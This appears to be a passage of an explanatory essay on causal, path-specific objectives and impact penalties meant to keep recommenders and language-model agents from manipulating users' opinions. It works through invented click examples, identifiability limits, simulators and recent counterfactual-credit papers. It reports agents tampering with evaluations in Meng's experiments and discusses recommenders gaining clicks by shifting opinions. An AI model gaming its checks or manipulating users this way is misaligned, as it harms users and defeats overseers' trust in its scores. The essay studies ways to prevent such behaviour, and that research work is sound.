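The designer chooses the distance function $\delta$, along with $c$ and $\pi'$. It doesn't matter whether the change in $W$ helps the agent.

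The graphical test is also easier to meet. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ exactly when the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to a utility variable, which can be separate paths. Both are needed because no policy can change $W$ if the decision can't affect it, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if the decision can't affect utility. When both paths exist, we can build a model in which $W$ and utility both copy the decision, so that earning the utility means changing $W$. Cutting the arrow from opinions to clicks therefore removes the control incentive on opinions, but an impact incentive remains possible.

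Ana, Ben and Cara, the three invented users whose opinions become strong if they see political posts, show the difference. With neutral posts as both the baseline and the default action, their incentives are:

| | Control, ordinary objective | Impact, ordinary objective | Control, path-specific objective | Impact, path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
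| Cara | No | Yes | No | Yes |

As before, the path-specific objective leads the recommender to withhold political posts from Ana but show them to Ben and Cara, who already like them. An echo chamber can form because, at each step, the recommender shows users posts that match their current tastes. This strengthens those tastes, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises the change.

Carey suggests choosing between the methods by the kind of harm a designer fears. A path-specific objective removes the recommender's incentive to manipulate people and leaves users free to develop new interests. It does not help if the fear is that politically motivated writers will draw users into extremism, but an impact measure gives the recommender an incentive to suppress their posts.

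An impact measure also requires knowing what a user's opinions would have been under a different policy. Carey notes that a designer could instead compare the distributions of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. But the distribution could stay the same even if a recommender moved a thousand users from left to right and another thousand from right to left.

### Combining the two methods

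A path-specific objective can remove the motive for manipulation, and a penalty on changes in opinion can be added to limit side effects. But Carey points out that adding the penalty brings back the control incentive, because the agent's score depends on opinions again, through a path from the posts through opinions to utility. The agent no longer gains clicks by changing people's minds, but it does gain by keeping their opinions at the baseline, which again puts the user with a new interest in astronomy at risk.

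The combination can even protect people less well than a penalty alone. Suppose the penalty for making someone's opinions strong is 25 clicks. Neutral posts score 30 for each of the three users, and political posts score as follows:

| | Actual clicks minus penalty | Path-specific score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 0 |
| Ben | 25 | 35 |
| Cara | 25 | 25 |

With the penalty alone, all three users see neutral posts. With both methods, Ben sees political ones, because the path-specific calculation leaves out the drop in clicks that his strong opinions would cause. The combination does better when the penalty is small. If the penalty is 10 clicks, using it alone protects nobody, because political posts would score 40 for each user. The combination still protects Ana.

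A penalty on only harmful changes would not apply to the interest in astronomy. Lindner and colleagues argue that impact measures need a notion of value like this, because side effects can be good or neutral as well as bad. For opinions, however, the designer would again have to define which changes are harmful, as with shielding.

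## Estimating the objective for agents that act over many steps

To compute a path-specific objective, a designer must know what users' opinions would have been under the default action. If the agent acts once and collects its reward at the next step, experiments can supply the score, provided that the noise terms are independent. Over more steps they generally cannot, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The obstacle is a recanting witness, a variable that has to pass on two different values. (Their sentence about this contains a stray "no" that reverses the criterion. The effect is unidentifiable if there is such a variable, not if there is none.)

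### A discussion group with two roles

Suppose a recommender shows each user one post, which may lead her to join a discussion group. The group is part of the robust state, which the recommender may influence. A week later, membership affects her clicks in two ways. The group's threads give her more to click on, and the group has made her opinions strong. Her opinions are the delicate state. These are the invented clicks per user in the second week:

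| | Moderate opinions | Strong opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the group | 10 | 10 |
| In the group | 20 | 40 |

40 percent of users join after the default post, and 50 percent join after an alternative post. Everyone who joins develops strong opinions, and nobody else does. The default therefore gets 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 clicks per user, and the alternative gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25.

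The path-specific objective should credit the alternative with the clicks that come from drawing people into the group, but not with those that come from changing their opinions. To calculate it, we give each user the membership she would have after the alternative and the opinions she would have after the default. Those opinions depend on whether she would have joined after the default, so membership takes two values at once. If $q$ is the share of users who would join after either post, the score is

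$$40q + 20(0.5 - q) + 10 \times 0.5 = 15 + 20q$$

The share $q$ can range from 0 to 0.4. If everyone who would join after the default would also join after the alternative, the alternative scores 23, which is 1 more than the default. If the two posts attract entirely different people, the alternative scores 15, which is 7 less than the default.

An experiment can measure the 40 and 50 percent, but not the overlap, because each user sees only one post. Showing a user the other post a month later wouldn't help, because the first may already have changed her. Even researchers who could put people in the group and set their opinions would learn only the numbers in the table of clicks.

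The problem doesn't arise if the objective counts only the first step, because the group has not yet had time to affect anyone's opinions. It can also be absent over longer periods. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* analyzes an effect with two rounds of treatment. Some variables respond to the new treatments and others to the reference treatments, but each variable passes a single value to everything it influences, so there is no recanting witness.

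A designer could switch to a similar objective that can be identified from data. For a graph of this shape, Le and colleagues list five nested counterfactuals that separate the paths. Four are identifiable under standard assumptions, but the path-specific objective needs the fifth. Two of the identifiable ones are similar to it. One lets opinions respond to the group, which gives the alternative post 25 clicks and rewards the recommender for changing opinions that way. The other keeps both opinions and membership at their default values, so the alternative scores 22, the same as the default, and the recommender gets no credit for a popular group.

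### Running the same user twice

Farquhar and colleagues' answer is to compute the objective in a simulator, where the designer controls the noise. The simulator can run the same user under both posts, so the designer can count the overlap $q$. But the designer has also assumed that the simulator's equations are right, which is a stronger assumption than that its predictions are right. Suppose the simulator gives each user a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and has her join after the default post if $u$ is below 0.4. A programmer could write the rule for the alternative post in several ways:

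| She joins after the alternative if | Share joining after both | Score relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ is below 0.5 | 40% | +1 |
| a fresh random number is below 0.5 | 20% | −3 |
| $u$ is 0.5 or more | 0% | −7 |

All three simulators reproduce the result of every experiment, yet a recommender trained in the first will show the alternative post and one trained in either of the others will show the default. The designer might be able to choose between the simulators by looking at the posts. If the alternative is the default with a warmer invitation, it's plausible that nobody who would join after the default would refuse after the alternative, in which case the first rule is correct. If the posts appeal to different tastes, the designer has little basis for choosing.

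The developer can know the language model's noise, because the developer's own software generates it. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses this to work out which decisions helped an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The model chooses each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Surio and colleagues change one of the agent's decisions and rerun the rest of the episode with the same random numbers. They index the numbers by turn and line, so that changing the length of a query doesn't change which numbers later turns use.

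This cut the share of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7 percent, with reruns that used fresh noise, to 6.9 percent. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 37.4 to 42.7 percent for a small model and from 42.0 to 46.5 percent for a larger one, compared with a standard method that gives every token in an episode the same credit.

Surio and colleagues estimate the effect of a decision along all paths. They prove that their estimate is correct on average however the noise is shared between the two runs, so a poor match between the runs only makes the estimate less precise. This guarantee does not extend to path-specific effects. In the discussion group example, the alternative post gets 25 actual clicks under all three rules, but its path-specific score depends on the rule.

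Matching the noise is also hard once the two runs contain different text. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) found that the match fails if the software sorts the vocabulary by probability before it draws a token. Exact replay also requires that a server's results don't depend on which other requests it processes at the same time.

### Keeping the imputed opinions fixed

The opinions that the designer fills in must not depend on the action being considered or on the policy being trained. If they depended on the policy, the objective would change as the agent learned. Suppose political posts get 60 clicks from users with moderate opinions and 30 from users with strong ones, while neutral posts get 40 from either group. Political posts make opinions strong, and neutral posts leave them moderate. If the designer fills in the opinions that the current policy produces,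 those opinions are strong while the recommender shows political posts, so neutral posts score higher, 40 to 30. Once the recommender switches to neutral posts, the filled-in opinions are moderate, and political posts score higher, 60 to 40. A recommender that always switches to the higher-scoring option therefore never settles on a policy.

When neutral posts are the fixed default, training settles on political posts. These score 60 but actually get 30 clicks, fewer than neutral posts would get, so a stable target doesn't ensure a good result.

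Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, uses a compromise in a related setting. A frozen copy of the language model continues the episode after each altered step, and training replaces the copy every 200 updates. If a recommender's designer periodically replaced the default policy in the same way, opinions could shift in stages, because each new default would include the changes caused by the previous recommender, and the next recommender would add to them.

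*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) meets a similar independence condition when it scores two cooperating language models. The first model's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the second model gets when it answers alone. The second model produces its solo answer without the first model's output, so subtracting that reward doesn't bias the first model's training.

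### What a platform would have to measure

To estimate the objective for real users, a designer needs to know their opinions over time, how those opinions would have developed under the default, and how clicks depend on opinions when the posts stay the same. But platforms mostly record posts and clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to infer preferences from such records. It assumes a rule for how people choose. If $u_t$ is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences at time $t$ and $x$ describes an item in the same terms, then

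$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is how common the item is among those on offer and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks what she prefers. A neural network reads a user's past options and choices and estimates her present preferences, which the rule converts into a prediction of her next choice. The researchers train the network on how well it predicts real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let the network simulate a user's choices one by one and add each simulated choice to her history.

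They tested the method on simulated users because they could check the inferred preferences against the true ones only in simulation. With 10,000 histories of ten choices each, the network predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact way preferences change. The network was less accurate at evaluating recommenders. The table gives the actual and estimated value of the recommendations, scored by the preferences users ended up with and by those they would have had under random recommendations. The penalised recommender lost points for shifting preferences.

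| Recommender | Preferences used for scoring | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Final | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| No penalty | Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalty | Final | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Penalty | Under random recommendations | 4.57 | 3.88 |

The gap between the two scores indicates how far a recommender has moved people towards liking what it shows them. The recommender without a penalty caused the largest shift, and the method missed more than half of it: the actual gap is 8.6, but the estimated gap is 3.5. The estimates still rank the two recommenders correctly, which may be enough for an audit.

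The method can also fail if its choice rule is wrong. It infers preferences only from choices, so if a user clicks from boredom or outrage, it will infer that she likes what she clicked on. In the simulation, a wrong rule also made predictions of users' choices worse, so a platform would have some warning. The researchers expect the method to need much more data for real people, because their preferences also change with their beliefs about the world.

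Surveys can measure opinions more directly, but a designer would still need to know how much of any extra engagement came through a change in opinions. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts a split of this kind for students. The tutoring system's total effect on exam scores was 0.162. The estimated effect through engagement was 0.193 when engagement meant time spent and 0.153 when it meant exercises attempted. This leaves almost no effect through other paths, so a designer who treated engagement as delicate would give the tutor practically no credit for the improvement.

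This split requires that nothing unmeasured affects both engagement and exam scores. Motivation is an obvious possible exception, and the study tests how sensitive its result is to such a factor. The study also compares only two tutoring systems, whereas an agent in training needs a score for every action it considers. According to *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025), mediation analysis is well developed for single decisions, but researchers have only recently extended it to reinforcement learning.

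Some counterfactuals that look unmeasurable can be measured if an experimenter intervenes at the right moment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers how well an action would have worked for decision-makers who were about to choose a different one. Ordinary experiments can't measure this, but an experimenter can by interrupting decision-makers, recording the action each one intended and then assigning an action at random. This method wouldn't reveal the overlap in the discussion group example, because a user who has seen one post has no intention about an invitation she never received.

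### Drawing the graph for a language-model agent

Part of the graph for a language-model agent is easy to obtain, because a developer can read the agent's steps from the software's logs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model in which each step is a variable. It defines interventions such as redrawing an action, changing what a tool returned, or swapping the model from some step onwards. The paper doesn't cover real tools with side effects, such as sending an email, which a developer can't undo before a second run.

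When several agents act, one agent's action can also affect the outcome through later agents' responses. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024) splits the effect of an agent's action into a part that passes through all later agents' actions and a part that depends on how the state of the environment changes. The second part is a path-specific effect calculated over many steps. The decomposition is meant to explain an outcome after the fact, not to train agents.

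People are harder to include in these estimates. Suppose a chatbot discusses a proposed bypass with a resident, and its designer treats her opinion of the bypass as delicate and her knowledge of the facts as robust. After the chatbot mentions the risk of flooding, she writes that she now opposes the road because of that risk. Scoring the chatbot's answer requires the message she would have sent if she had learned about the risk without changing her mind. It isn't clear what that message would be, because learning about the risk is what changed her mind. The designer must either credit the chatbot for informing her, and so accept some influence on her opinion, or leave it with no incentive to tell her relevant facts.

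Farquhar and colleagues say their method is limited partly because it is unclear how to divide a real setting into variables and because psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe. They leave the division to the designer. A language model could propose the graph or write the missing message, but it should not be the model being trained. Otherwise, the filled-in opinions would depend on the current policy, and training could push them in whatever direction raised the score.

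Even with a correct graph, the calculation can depend on situations that rarely occur. Mahale illustrates this with an invented agent that retrieves one of two documents and then makes a tool call, which follows the document 90 percent of the time. To find the direct effect of the retrieval, Mahale changes the document but keeps the original tool call. The agent would make that call with the new document only 10 percent of the time. Likewise, if a chatbot usually persuades people, few users would hear its arguments and keep their old opinions, yet its score would depend on how those users behave.

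### Causal rewards so far

No published study appears to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective as Farquhar and colleagues define it. MONA's experiments used a language model, but MONA cuts off later rewards instead of the causal paths through a chosen variable.

The closest attempt is *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025), which rewards a model when its prompt influences its reasoning and both influence its answer. It measures influence by how strongly small changes in one piece of text affect the next. To isolate the prompt's direct influence on the answer, it subtracts an estimate of the influence that runs through the reasoning. The paper describes the measure as a first-order approximation around the observed text, not a direct effect in the sense of mediation analysis. All the variables are inside the model, so the method doesn't have to estimate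 a person's opinions.

Other methods reward individual steps for their contribution to the final result. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) supplements the reward for a correct answer with a "causal counterfactual reward" for each stretch of reasoning. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes methods that replace a turn with a stated default and use a model to predict the outcome. The survey warns that changing the default or the model changes the quantity being estimated, much as changing the default action does for a path-specific objective.

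Meng's method replaces an agent's action $a_t$ with an altered one, for example by deleting a step or substituting other evidence, and lets the frozen copy $\mu$ finish the task both ways. With $h_t$ for the history so far, $g_k$ for the kind of alteration, $\tau$ for the rest of the episode and $Y$ for verified success, the step's contribution is

$$\Delta_t = E_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[Y(h_t, a_t, \tau)\big] - E_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[Y(h_t, g_k(h_t, a_t), \tau)\big]$$

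In both terms, everything after the step can change in response, so this is a total effect conditional on the copy taking over. Meng explicitly does not claim to recover an unconditional path-specific effect.

Agents trained this way succeeded in 78.9 percent of tasks, compared with 75.4 percent for agents trained on the same altered runs without the causal estimate. They cheated, for example by tampering with the evaluation, in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for the other agents. Explicit limits on bad behaviour accounted for much of this reduction. The cheating rate was 8.8 percent without the counterfactual reward and 12.9 percent without the limits. In a revised version of the paper with different tasks, Meng gave both methods the same data for a single training update. The causal estimate's advantage was 0.12 points on one benchmark and 0.36 on another, neither clearly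 different from zero.

### Training against an estimate

An agent trained on an estimated score will tend to choose actions whose scores are overestimated. Suppose 100 posts have the same true path-specific score, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 clicks. The highest estimate will be about 5 clicks too high. This wouldn't matter much if the errors were unrelated to influence, because the recommender would merely pick a mediocre post.

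In the simulated study of preference shifts, however, the errors did depend on influence. The researchers trained recommenders inside an estimated model of users and scored the recommendations by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. For a recommender trained without a penalty, the score estimated with the model was 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. For one trained with the penalty, the estimated and true scores were nearly equal, at 4.41 and 4.43. The penalty therefore worked even though the model was imperfect, at least in a simulation where users followed the assumed choice rule.

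Meng's revised paper provides some evidence from language models. After Meng corrupted a fifth of the answer-checking program's labels, the share of answers on one benchmark that were both correct and fully supported fell from 36.8 to 30.2 percent. That was about the same as for a simpler counterfactual method. Meng expects systematically wrong comparisons to be the main cause of failure in real use, because no statistical correction can fix them. Estimates of a user's unchanged opinions would be especially prone to such errors, since no program can check what she would have thought.
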